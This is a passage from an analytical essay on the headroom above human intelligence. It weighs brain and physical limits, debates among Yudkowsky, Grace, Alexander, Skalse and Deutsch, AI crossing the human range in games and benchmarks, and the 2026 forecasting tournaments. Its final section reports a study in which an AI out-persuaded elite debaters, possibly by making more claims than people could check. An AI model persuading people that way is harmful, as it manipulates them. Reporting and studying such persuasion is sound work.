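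Hsu can point to animal breeding, which has taken some traits far beyond their original range. Broiler chickens from 2005 grew to more than four times the weight of a 1957 breed at the same age. But the modern birds are prone to heart and leg problems, and growing heavier is a much simpler goal than reasoning better.

The amount of headroom depends heavily on how far the effects add up. If they did so for only the first tenth of the way, the result would be a person with an IQ of about 206. If IQ follows a normal curve, the most intelligent of eight billion people already has an IQ of about 195. Hsu's argument therefore supports large headroom only if the effects keep adding up well beyond anything geneticists have observed.

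### Limits on brains and limits on minds

A limit on brains needn't apply to other minds. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) lists constraints on the brain that artificial systems may not share, including energy supply, memory and the number of cells that fit inside a skull. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while modern processors run at about 2 billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Optical signals travel about a million times faster than nerve impulses. Carlsmith concludes that human abilities are far from any hard limit.

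These ratios show that neurons limit the speed of human thought, and that other materials don't have the same speed limit. They don't measure how much faster a machine can think. A brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another, and a great many work at the same time, so a processor with a much faster clock may still need longer than a person to recognise a face if it does only a few operations per cycle.

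The psychologist Tom Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, groups the constraints on people into limited time, limited computation and limited communication. People have less than a million hours in which to learn, whereas OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 on over 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which Griffiths equates to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. Engineers can also copy everything a trained machine has learned to another machine, but people can't copy what they know into another brain, so each generation has to learn to read from scratch.

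Griffiths thinks these limits explain some of the strengths of human intelligence. People learn quickly from a few examples because they have no time for thousands, and they break problems into parts because they can't calculate a whole solution at once. For example, the fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube need around 50 moves and use methods that fit into a short booklet. Computers have found solutions of no more than 20 moves for every position, but these take up a very large lookup table. The human method may be close to the best that a human memory can hold, but its solutions are still much longer than the shortest ones.

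The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that minds in general face a limit. As Kaura describes his argument, improving one mental skill tends to make others worse, so a generalist will always lose to specialists. Kaura replies that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others too. But healthier brains could be better at everything even if every brain has to trade one skill against another. Similarly, rich people tend to have both larger houses and better cars, even though money spent on a house can't be spent on a car.

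Kaura replies more convincingly that brains devote resources to many things reasoning doesn't require, such as keeping their cells alive, resisting disease and managing relationships within a group. A machine could put those resources into reasoning instead. It might also be able to switch between ways of thinking when the task changes, rather than settling on one compromise for every task.

### Whether the brain is near the limits of physics

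Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued in a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong that the brain is close to the limits of physical efficiency for a conventional computer. If so, a machine using the same power couldn't do vastly more computation.

One physical limit is Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information at temperature T requires at least

$$kT\ln 2$$

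of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. If each handles about one signal a second, a brain running on 20 watts uses between 7 million and 70 million times the Landauer minimum for each signal.

This seems to leave plenty of room for improvement. Cannell replies that the minimum for one bit is the wrong comparison, because a synapse does a calculation that would take many bits on a digital computer, and reliable bits need far more energy than the minimum. He also thinks that sending signals along nerve fibres uses a large part of the energy, however efficient the calculation is.

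Critics have replied that this last energy requirement depends on the kind of wire, and that no law of physics fixes it at the brain's level. Light can travel kilometres along an optical fibre and lose little of its energy. Reversible computers could in principle avoid most of the energy loss from erasing information, though nobody has built a useful one on a large scale.

A more serious problem is that efficient hardware can run an inefficient method. A person who takes 30 seconds to multiply two three-digit numbers mentally uses about 600 joules of brain energy. A computer chip can do the same multiplication with less than a millionth of a joule. The brain's neurons may be excellent components, but they are arranged in a way that makes them bad at arithmetic. Nobody knows how much better they could be arranged for science or strategy.

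Efficiency doesn't limit total computation either. An AI data centre drawing 946 megawatts would use as much power as about 47 million brains. Even if its chips needed a thousand times as much energy as a brain for the same computation, it could do as much computation as about 47,000 brains.

Using 47 million times as much power as a brain doesn't necessarily make the data centre 47 million times as intelligent as a person, or even 47,000 times. Similarly, we wouldn't call Spain, with its roughly 47 million brains, 47 million times as intelligent as one Spaniard. The data centre's intelligence also depends on its chips and software, and it divides its power among many separate tasks. Returns to power may diminish too. If each doubling of power improves performance by the same amount, a 47-million-fold increase provides only about 25 of those improvements.

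### How far to move the prior

The trade-off arguments are strongest for human brains with a few simple changes. If such a change could make people ten times better than the best humans at important mental tasks, we would probably have seen it by now through a natural mutation or a drug. We know of no such case, which is perhaps ten times as likely if no such change exists as if one does.

Trade-offs are weaker evidence of a limit if engineers can redesign the whole brain and provide plenty of food and safe births. Hsu's argument supports a high ceiling here, but it depends on effects that nobody has tested that far outside the normal range. The trade-offs and Hsu's argument roughly cancel out, so it is reasonable to leave the prior unchanged.

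Cannell's argument deserves some weight for machines that run on 20 watts. It covers the amount of computation but not how well a mind uses it, so halving the odds of a high ceiling on their intelligence seems enough.

The limits that food and childbirth place on human brains are no evidence either way about machines with a data centre's power, because those limits would be the same whatever machines could do. Carlsmith's list of constraints does favour a high ceiling. If we measure the amount of work done, copying alone is nearly decisive, because once a machine can do the best person's work on less than a tenth of the available power, ten copies can do ten times as much. If we measure how hard a problem the machine can solve, the advantage is less certain, since ten average mathematicians may never find a proof that one great mathematician would. But more speed and memory allow a longer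 search, which should help with many hard problems, so a factor of 5 seems reasonable.

The table applies these rough factors to the share prior and the log prior. The probability that the ceiling is more than ten times the best human level was 10 per cent under the share prior and 83 per cent under the log prior.

| Population | Bayes factor for a ceiling above ten times the best human level | Share prior becomes | Log prior becomes |
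|---|---|---|---|
| Human brains with a few simple changes | 1/10 | 1% | 33% |
| Fully redesigned brains | 1 | 10% | 83% |
| Machines running on 20 watts | 1/2 | 5% | 71% |
| Machines with a data centre's power, on hard problems | 5 | 36% | 96% |

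## What do the differences between animals, ordinary people and geniuses show?

A chimpanzee's brain has the same main parts as a person's, but only people have built cities and radio telescopes. If fairly small changes to a brain made that much difference once, further changes might do so again, and minds far more intelligent than ours would then be possible. The argument depends on how much the minds we know differ in intelligence, and on whether whatever separated humans from other apes could happen again.

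### Yudkowsky's scale

Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the low end of a long scale of intelligence, with the last two at almost the same point. The scale people use in everyday life runs only from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky puts these two close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps some minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain differs from both by far more.

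If this picture is right, nothing special should happen at the human level. A machine that needed ten years to get from a mouse's level to a chimpanzee's might pass from the village idiot to Einstein in a day and then keep going.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Yudkowsky in 2006 that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Their disagreement is partly about what the line measures. Einstein's brain was similar in design to the village idiot's, but his physics was far beyond anything the village idiot could have produced. Headroom concerns performance, so we can't judge it from similarity of design alone.

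Yudkowsky filled the right-hand side of the drawing with planet-sized brains and other minds from science fiction, and admitted that generalising from fiction is a fallacy, so the drawing itself isn't evidence that any mind could be there. The evidence has to come from the steep rise between chimpanzees and people. If the ceiling were just above us, performance would have to climb steeply up to the human level and then flatten almost at once, which would be a coincidence unless the climb was a one-off.

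### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* used the history of games to test whether the human range is narrow. In several board games, programs took decades to progress from beating a weak amateur to beating the champion. If the range were narrow, that progress should have been quick.

The first chess programs played about as well as a human beginner, and the best programs took about another 49 years to become superhuman, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Grace (2020) estimated in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that Go programs took more than 30 years, ending in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. AI Impacts (2020) gives over 30 years for draughts and about 20 for the video game StarCraft, though StarCraft programs had reached only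 a high professional level.

Programs that classify photographs crossed the human range much faster. They took over 14 years to match an untrained person but only three more to match a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

| Task | Years to reach a beginner or untrained person | Years from there to the best or trained people | Years since then, up to 2020 |
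|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 | about 11 |
| Go | under 19 | over 30 | 3 |
| Classifying photographs | over 14 | 3 | 5 |

The number of years machines spent inside the human range depends on how hard people worked on each problem and how fast computers improved, as well as on how wide the range is. A fairer measure compares that time with the time machines spent below the range. By this measure, chess and photographs give opposite answers. But chess has almost no levels of skill below the human range, because a mouse can't play at all and a programmer gives the machine the rules. Animals also recognise objects, so object recognition is a better test of Yudkowsky's picture, and the result fits it.

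AI Impacts also points to differences between people. In a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. AI Impacts acknowledges that training and motivation could explain much of these differences.

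### Crossings since 2022

Recent AI systems are crossing the human range faster than the old game programs did. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* placed people and AI models on one scale, using mostly technical and scientific tests. It estimates that the best models passed the average person in December 2022, educated non-specialists in February 2024 and experts in the field in May 2025. If the trend continues, they would pass the very best people in October 2027. Crossing the whole range would then take about five years, a tenth of the time it took in chess.

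On this scale the average person scores 0.55, an expert 2.54 and a top performer 4.53. Top performers are as far above experts as experts are above the average person, so humans seem to span a range of the scale rather than a single point. But most of the human groups had only two to four test results each, and the lab left out eight tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. When it included them, the average person scored higher than the experts.

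The lab's next analysis, *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), therefore used separate scales for different skills. In late August 2026, the best models probably outperformed every human group on scientific knowledge. They roughly matched educated non-specialists on long computer tasks. On abstract puzzles, they probably did better than the average person but worse than experts, although four of the ten runs placed them below the average person.

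*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) found that when AI does overtake experts, it usually goes from well below them to their level or above in one to two years. In late 2023, for example, the best model scored 39 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions on which experts scored 65 per cent, and models passed the experts within about a year. Those one to two years cover only the upper part of the human range, so we can't compare them directly with the 49 years in chess.

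AI has lately been improving quickly at almost everything, so it could cross the range of human ability in a short time even if that range isn't narrow. A sudden acceleration when AI reaches the human level would be better evidence of a narrow range, but *Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions* reports almost only straight-line trends and no such acceleration. So Yudkowsky seems to be right that the human level isn't special, but on these measures the range is wide enough for AI to spend years in it.

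### Better copies of the same design

If the human range is wide, Einstein did far better than an ordinary person with nearly the same brain. Katja Grace's work on human variation gives a reason to doubt that another small change would take someone equally far above Einstein, though the first gap might suggest it.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. Someone building their own car shouldn't expect it to match the fastest soon after it matches the slowest. The slowest may be a rocket car with a broken fuel tank. Fixing the tank could take an afternoon, while building a rocket car from scratch might take two centuries. Similarly, the smartest people may have better copies of the same human design. In Grace's most extreme example, a dead person's brain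 can closely resemble a living one, but AI didn't get close to the level of living humans just by passing the level of dead ones.

Harmful mutations would produce a wide range of intelligence however hard it was to improve on humans. Suppose each child is born with U new mutations that harm the brain, and each one reduces the expected number of surviving children by a fraction s. Mutations build up until selection removes them as fast as new ones arise, which happens when people carry an average of U/s. If each mutation lowers intelligence by a points and they occur independently, the standard deviation of intelligence is

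$$a\sqrt{U/s}.$$

For illustration, let U be 1, s be 1 per cent and a be 1.5 IQ points. People then carry 100 such mutations on average, and the standard deviation is 15 points, the same as on the real IQ scale. The formula doesn't include the difficulty of designing a better brain, so we would see the same variation whether improving on Einstein was easy or impossible.

The model does leave some room above Einstein. Someone with none of the mutations would be 150 points above average, but even the luckiest of eight billion people would carry more than 40 of them. Like Hsu's estimate, the 150-point figure assumes that the effects keep adding up far outside the observed range.

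Grace argues that mutations could cause most of the variation, though nobody has shown that they do, and that this possibility limits how much we can infer from differences between people. Her argument equally weakens the case for a quick crossing of the human range and the case for expecting a small change to produce another Einstein-sized gain.

### Alexander's attempts at a reconciliation

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander found both Yudkowsky's picture and Grace's data convincing, and tried to reconcile them in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). He thought that mutations could explain why people differ, but he would still expect the difference between a mouse and an ordinary person to be vastly greater than the differences between people.

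Perhaps people are bad at chess because their brains evolved for other things. Alexander compares this to a child whose powerful computer can run only the game Minecraft, so she has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. The calculator is very slow even though the computer is very fast. Chess champions might be people who can apply more of their brain's power to the game. This explains the board games well, but Alexander gives driving as a counterexample. Driving relies on seeing and moving, which brains did evolve for, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

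Machines might also be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that their average falls in the human range. The mixed results of 2026 look like this. Alexander still found it surprising that the average falls within the human range so often. One of his readers suggested a selection effect, in which people hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance, and so not for tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

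Alexander thought the best explanation was that humans are so far beyond other animals that the differences among humans are large too. He imagined an IQ scale for all animals on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If a machine took five years to reach 20 and kept improving at the same rate, it would take another 7.5 years to reach the village idiot's level and 37.5 more to reach Einstein's.

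There is no such scale, and the nearest substitute gives no clear answer. The encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is two and a half times as large as the step from mouse to chimpanzee if we subtract the quotients, but smaller if we divide them, a factor of three compared with a factor of five.

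If Alexander's explanation is right, it favours a high ceiling. Evolution would have raised intelligence enormously in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design works. He compared intelligence to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but can be made bigger by adding more hydrogen.

### Language as a one-time step

All of this assumes that people are much more intelligent than chimpanzees. In *How Smart Are Humans?*, the AI researcher Joar Skalse questions that assumption. Only humans have complex language, which lets them exchange ideas and build on what earlier generations learned. Skalse suggests that, apart from language, humans might be only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates. Orangutans can't go to space, but people without language couldn't either, and nobody knows whether orangutans with language would eventually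 manage it.

Skalse concludes that we might get "AI geniuses, but not AI gods". A species can acquire language only once, so if language explains most of the gap between humans and other apes, we can't expect a second gain of the same size.

It is hard to test how intelligent people would be without language. A girl known as Genie grew up in isolation until she was 13, and when she was 14, researchers estimated her mental age at between five and eight. But she had also suffered severe abuse and had very little stimulation, either of which could have held her back. Skalse's argument requires only the weaker claim that language is a great advantage at any level of intelligence, so it doesn't depend on such cases.

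One reader objected that communication takes place in the brain and is itself part of intelligence. This is a good objection, since a chimpanzee with perfect grammar might still be unable to learn calculus. Skalse's hypothesis holds only if the ability to use language is largely separate from the ability to understand difficult ideas, and nobody has shown that it is.

Another reader replied that machines could share knowledge far better than people do, because they can copy themselves. Merging two minds would be harder but might avoid the misunderstandings that language causes. And if humans started a civilisation as soon as they could, their language is probably a fairly primitive way of sharing knowledge.

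Skalse accepts that machines would have these advantages, but distinguishes a large group of roughly human minds from a single mind far beyond any human. The group could do more work than people can, but whether it could also solve much harder problems depends on how close the brain's way of thinking is to the best possible use of its resources. Skalse thinks we don't know how close it is.

In a separate exchange, a reader argued that human researchers are plainly far from the best possible. The reader's example was ReLU, a simple component now standard in neural networks. A paper showed its advantages in 2000, but the field ignored the paper for about ten years. Skalse answered that any mind with limited computing power has to skim most of what it reads, so even a very good one would often miss things that look obvious afterwards.

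Skalse's hypothesis weakens the extrapolation from chimpanzees but doesn't refute it. If ordinary changes to the brain caused the steep rise, the rise is perhaps three times as probable under a high ceiling as under a low one. If language caused it, the rise is about equally probable under either ceiling. If the two explanations are equally likely, the overall Bayes factor is 2. For machines with a data centre's power working on hard problems, this raises the probability that the ceiling is more than ten times the best human level from 36 to 53 per cent under the share prior, and from 96 to 98 per cent under the log prior.

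### Universal explainers

David Deutsch makes the stronger claim that people can understand anything that any mind can. A forum post, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who thought that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch says that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper already do. If other minds could understand things that we couldn't even with this help, part of the world would be inexplicable to us. He regards that idea as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

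In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argued from the theory of computation that a brain with enough time and memory can run any program that a computer can. Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the fifth or more of American adults who can't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip could explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that most of them lack the right ideas rather than the right brains. He compared them to a colleague who will never speak Mandarin because he isn't motivated enough to learn it. He guessed that even an ape could have a human mind if someone could make the necessary changes to its neurons.

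That last example shows that Deutsch's claim implies little about performance. If an ape's brain could in principle run a human mind, two brains can have the same potential even though one does physics and the other doesn't. His claim is therefore compatible with a mind as far above us in practice as we are above apes.

A person can also run a program without understanding it. A child could follow instructions for manipulating the symbols of an advanced proof without knowing what the proof is about. Deutsch thinks that understanding requires the right ideas as well as computation, but then the theory of computation doesn't guarantee that people can acquire every idea.

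### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that humans can never grasp some ideas. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that thing. He thought humans are probably closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness, as rats are to physics. He argued that we can't get the concept that would connect the two from introspection, which reveals consciousness but not the brain, or from the senses, which reveal the brain but not consciousness.

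McGinn thought that consciousness has an ordinary natural explanation that we happen to be unable to grasp. His view doesn't require anything supernatural, although Deutsch's reply to Rees suggests it would. Dogs can't learn calculus, but that doesn't make calculus supernatural.

However, it is hard to confirm that there is anything humans are unable to understand. People have failed to explain consciousness for centuries, but that could be because the problem is difficult or because they lack the right data. Rats also have no language for building new concepts out of old ones, so comparing ourselves with them may lead us to underestimate what we can understand.

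If McGinn is right, there are problems on which people would score zero however long they worked. There is enormous room to outperform people on those problems if a machine could solve them, but none if no possible mind could. His argument applies to minds that know consciousness and brains in the way we do, so it might not apply to a mind built differently.

If Deutsch is right, people could eventually understand anything a machine could, given unlimited time and memory. But headroom is about the best performance possible with stated resources, and differences in speed and memory alone can be enormous. A genius whose mind ran 10,000 times faster would finish a 40-year career's thinking in about a day and a half. Ten thousand copies of that mind would do 100 million years of thinking in one year, although they would still have to wait for experimental results.

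Deutsch replies that people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. That might let them keep up, but only by adding the machine's resources to their own. Minds could still surpass people who think at ordinary speed by just as much.

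## How close do humans come to the best possible performance on particular tasks?

Comparing mice, chimpanzees and people gives only indirect evidence about the limits of intelligence. For a few tasks, researchers have worked out exactly what perfect performance is, so we can measure how far the best people fall short. For many others, a machine does better than any person, so the gap between the best people and perfect performance must be at least as large as the machine's lead.

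### Games with known perfect play

People can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, as it has only 5,478 possible positions. Checkers is much harder, with about 5 × 10²⁰. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Their computers worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forwards from the start until they reached those positions. The best human player, Marion Tinsley, seems to have been close to perfect. He lost fewer than ten serious games in 45 years. In 1992 he played 39 games against Schaeffer's program Chinook, winning four, losing two and drawing the rest. A perfect player would have lost none, so Tinsley made a losing mistake in about one game in twenty.

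Chess as a whole is far too large to solve, but programmers have solved the endgames with seven or fewer pieces. Some of the results surprised experts, who had believed for more than a century that a player with only a knight could hold out against two bishops by setting up a certain defence. In 1983 a database built by the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that the bishops usually win, though it can take 66 moves.

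Thompson had earlier challenged a leading grandmaster, Walter Browne, to win with a king and queen against a king and rook. Textbooks called this a routine win, and a perfect player never needs more than 31 moves to capture the rook or give checkmate. Browne played the queen's side, and Thompson's database defended perfectly. On his first attempt Browne couldn't win within 50 moves, the limit under the rules of chess. He studied the endgame, tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move, which was at least 60 per cent more moves than a perfect player would have needed.

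### Chess and Go

In full games of chess we can only compare people with the best programs. Chess players have Elo ratings, and someone rated D points below an opponent can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player, has a rating of about 2,840, and the best programs are at least 700 points higher. When D is 700, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^1.75), or about 1.7 per cent. Carlsen could expect three or four draws in a hundred games and no wins. This is only approximate, because programs get their ratings mostly by playing other programs.

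Someone who plays only slightly better on each move can win nearly every game, so a score of 1.7 per cent does not necessarily mean the gap is enormous. Handicaps measure the gap more directly. According to Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put people back ahead when a computer first beat the world champion in 1997. Programs can now give the best players a handicap of about 2.4 pawns, which is less than a knight. Alexander estimates that three pawns are about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster.

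A perfect chess player might not be much better than today's programs. Most experts believe perfect chess ends in a draw, as perfect checkers does. If a perfect player beat the best program in one game out of ten and drew the rest, the Elo formula would put that player only 35 points higher. But nobody knows how often a perfect player would win.

In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. Professionals used to discuss how many they would need against a perfect player, and a common guess was about three. In January 2018 the program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then one of the strongest players in the world, and won. In December 2019 the former champion Lee Sedol took two stones in two games against another program, HanDol, and won one of them. So those programs were roughly two stones better than the best people, which is still less than the common guess for a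 perfect player.

Professional Go players had misjudged some moves. Programs won with moves that teachers had long called mistakes, such as invading a corner very early in the game. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but it rose after 2016, when professionals began learning from AI. In 2015 someone could easily have mistaken that plateau for the limit of human ability.

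In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether top chess players could learn from a machine. They extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had mastered chess by playing against itself, and chose positions that illustrated those concepts. Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions and studied AlphaZero's moves, and all four then did better on new positions. The group is too small to show how much people could learn, but the result suggests that part of AlphaZero's lead comes from knowledge that people can acquire. However, no amount of study would let a person check tens of thousands of positions a second, as AlphaZero can.

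### Sight, touch and short routes

People invented chess only about 1,500 years ago, so evolution has had no time to adapt brains to it. Eyes have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, so we might expect them to be much closer to perfect.

A rod cell in the eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. But in 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne found that people needed between 54 and 148 photons at the surface of the eye to see a faint flash more often than not. Most of those photons were never absorbed by a rod. The best laboratory detectors register more than 90% of single photons. The whole eye, which has to catch the light first, therefore has room to improve by a factor of roughly 100, although a rod cell that has already absorbed a photon has almost none.

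The brain also has to combine information from different senses. Suppose someone judges the height of a ridge by sight with a typical error of 3 millimetres, and by touch with a typical error of 4 millimetres. The best method is to average the two estimates and give more weight to the more reliable one. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2 \times 4^2}{3^2 + 4^2}} = 2.4 \text{ millimetres}.$$

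Marc Ernst and Martin Banks (2002) asked people to judge an object's height by sight and touch. People came close to the best result possible with those two unreliable senses, though anyone with a good ruler could do better.

People often fail to reach even this kind of optimum. Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison (2018) collected many examples in *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making*. For instance, people looking for a faint signal should report it more readily when it is present on most trials, and they do, but usually not by enough. Rahnev and Denison argued that psychologists should spend less time debating whether perception is optimal and more time working out how people make these decisions.

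People are also good at drawing a short route through a set of points, as François Chollet noted. With ten or twenty points, their routes are typically only a few per cent longer than the shortest one, and with about a hundred points they are roughly 10 per cent longer. Even a perfect solver could not shorten those routes by much more than that. There is far more room for improvement in speed. A computer can find the shortest route through a hundred points in less than a second, while a person needs minutes to draw a slightly longer one.

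### Irreducible error

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think chess is unusual in leaving machines so much room to beat people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argued that many real-world tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from chance and can't be removed by any amount of intelligence. They think people are already close to that limit in some important tasks. They predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

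The Brier score, a common way of grading forecasts, shows how chance limits everyone. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the available information makes an event's probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

Suppose a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning and the forecaster says 60 per cent. The expected score is 0.22, compared with 0.21 for a forecast of 70 per cent, so even a ten-point error adds less than 5 per cent to the score.

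But p depends on what the forecaster can find out. Someone who read every local newspaper in the country might learn enough to put the candidate's chances at 95 per cent, which would bring the expected score down to about 0.05. Sotala points out in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that limits to prediction don't imply that people are particularly close to them. Ordinary forecasters certainly aren't close to them. In a 2015 study described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters, the people with the best records, predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead.

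Daniel Reeves thinks the best forecasters predict almost as well as possible. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, published in his newsletter AGI Friday, he describes a study of prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The markets predicted baseball games, American football games and film revenues only slightly better than very simple statistical models did. He concludes that most events people care about are roughly as hard to predict as next month's weather.

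Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make games hard to predict, for example by limiting what each team can spend on players. In the comparison he uses, professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus beat an uninformed guess by 0.13 Brier points on questions that were mostly about geopolitics. The sports markets in Reeves's study beat an uninformed guess by only 0.04. This shows that geopolitics is more predictable than sport, but not how much geopolitical forecasts could improve.

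Alexander estimated the limits of forecasting from the size of past improvements, such as the progress of chess programs beyond the best human players. His three estimates put the best possible forecaster at between 56 and 85 on a scale where professionals score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. If a market gave a 50 per cent chance to something that was going to happen, such a forecaster would on average say between 54 and 62 per cent. Alexander admits that the estimates are rough. They also assume what they are supposed to show, since one of them works only if forecasting has about as much room for improvement beyond humans as chess. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond people.

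### Forecasting tournaments in 2026

AI forecasters have improved quickly, but *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals on Metaculus outscored the bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and led by 20 points in the last one. Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027.

By July, AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on another test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, divides a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The gap between its performance and the superforecasters' had a p-value of 0.41, so a gap at least that large would often arise by chance between equally good forecasters,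 though this doesn't prove they are equally good. The superforecasters also made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from the newer systems, so the institute had to adjust for this statistically.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from two years ago. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human superforecasters, but the objection is fair. The institute plans to collect new human forecasts this autumn.

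Another problem is that forecasters can see the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) compared the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with that price. At least 442 did worse, and none was clearly better after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came close. So on these questions, a program that copied the price would look about as good as a superforecaster.

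On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes tournament results like these as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. The forecaster also thinks AI still has obvious room to improve, since it can't read some web pages that people can. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts said they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

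Some AI developers have made money by betting against the markets. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, about 55,000 times the stake. With fair bets, the chance of doing this is at most 1 in 55,000, so the result would be impressive if we had chosen the developer in advance. But if a million people tried it, we would expect up to 18 to succeed by luck, and we would hear about them rather than the others.

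If people are near the best possible performance at forecasting, AI should catch up with them and then level off. If they are far below it, AI should catch up and keep improving. The results so far show AI catching up, which both views predict, so the Bayes factor is about 1. The essay *AI is not normal technology* treats Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be falsified, which is premature for forecasting.

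### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI that argued for it. The chats typically lasted about 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

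| Persuaders | Increase in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered a top prize of £1,000. Coaching that let them see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations didn't significantly improve their results. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

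The AI's lead came mostly from how much it could write. It answered in less than a second with messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, so the AI may have won partly by making more claims than people could check.

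The gap between human and best possible performance therefore depends on the resources allowed. With an AI's writing speed, it is possible to change attitudes at least 40 per cent more than the best human group did. The experiment showed no such gap at human speed, though a better AI might still change attitudes more with 50 words than a champion debater can.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

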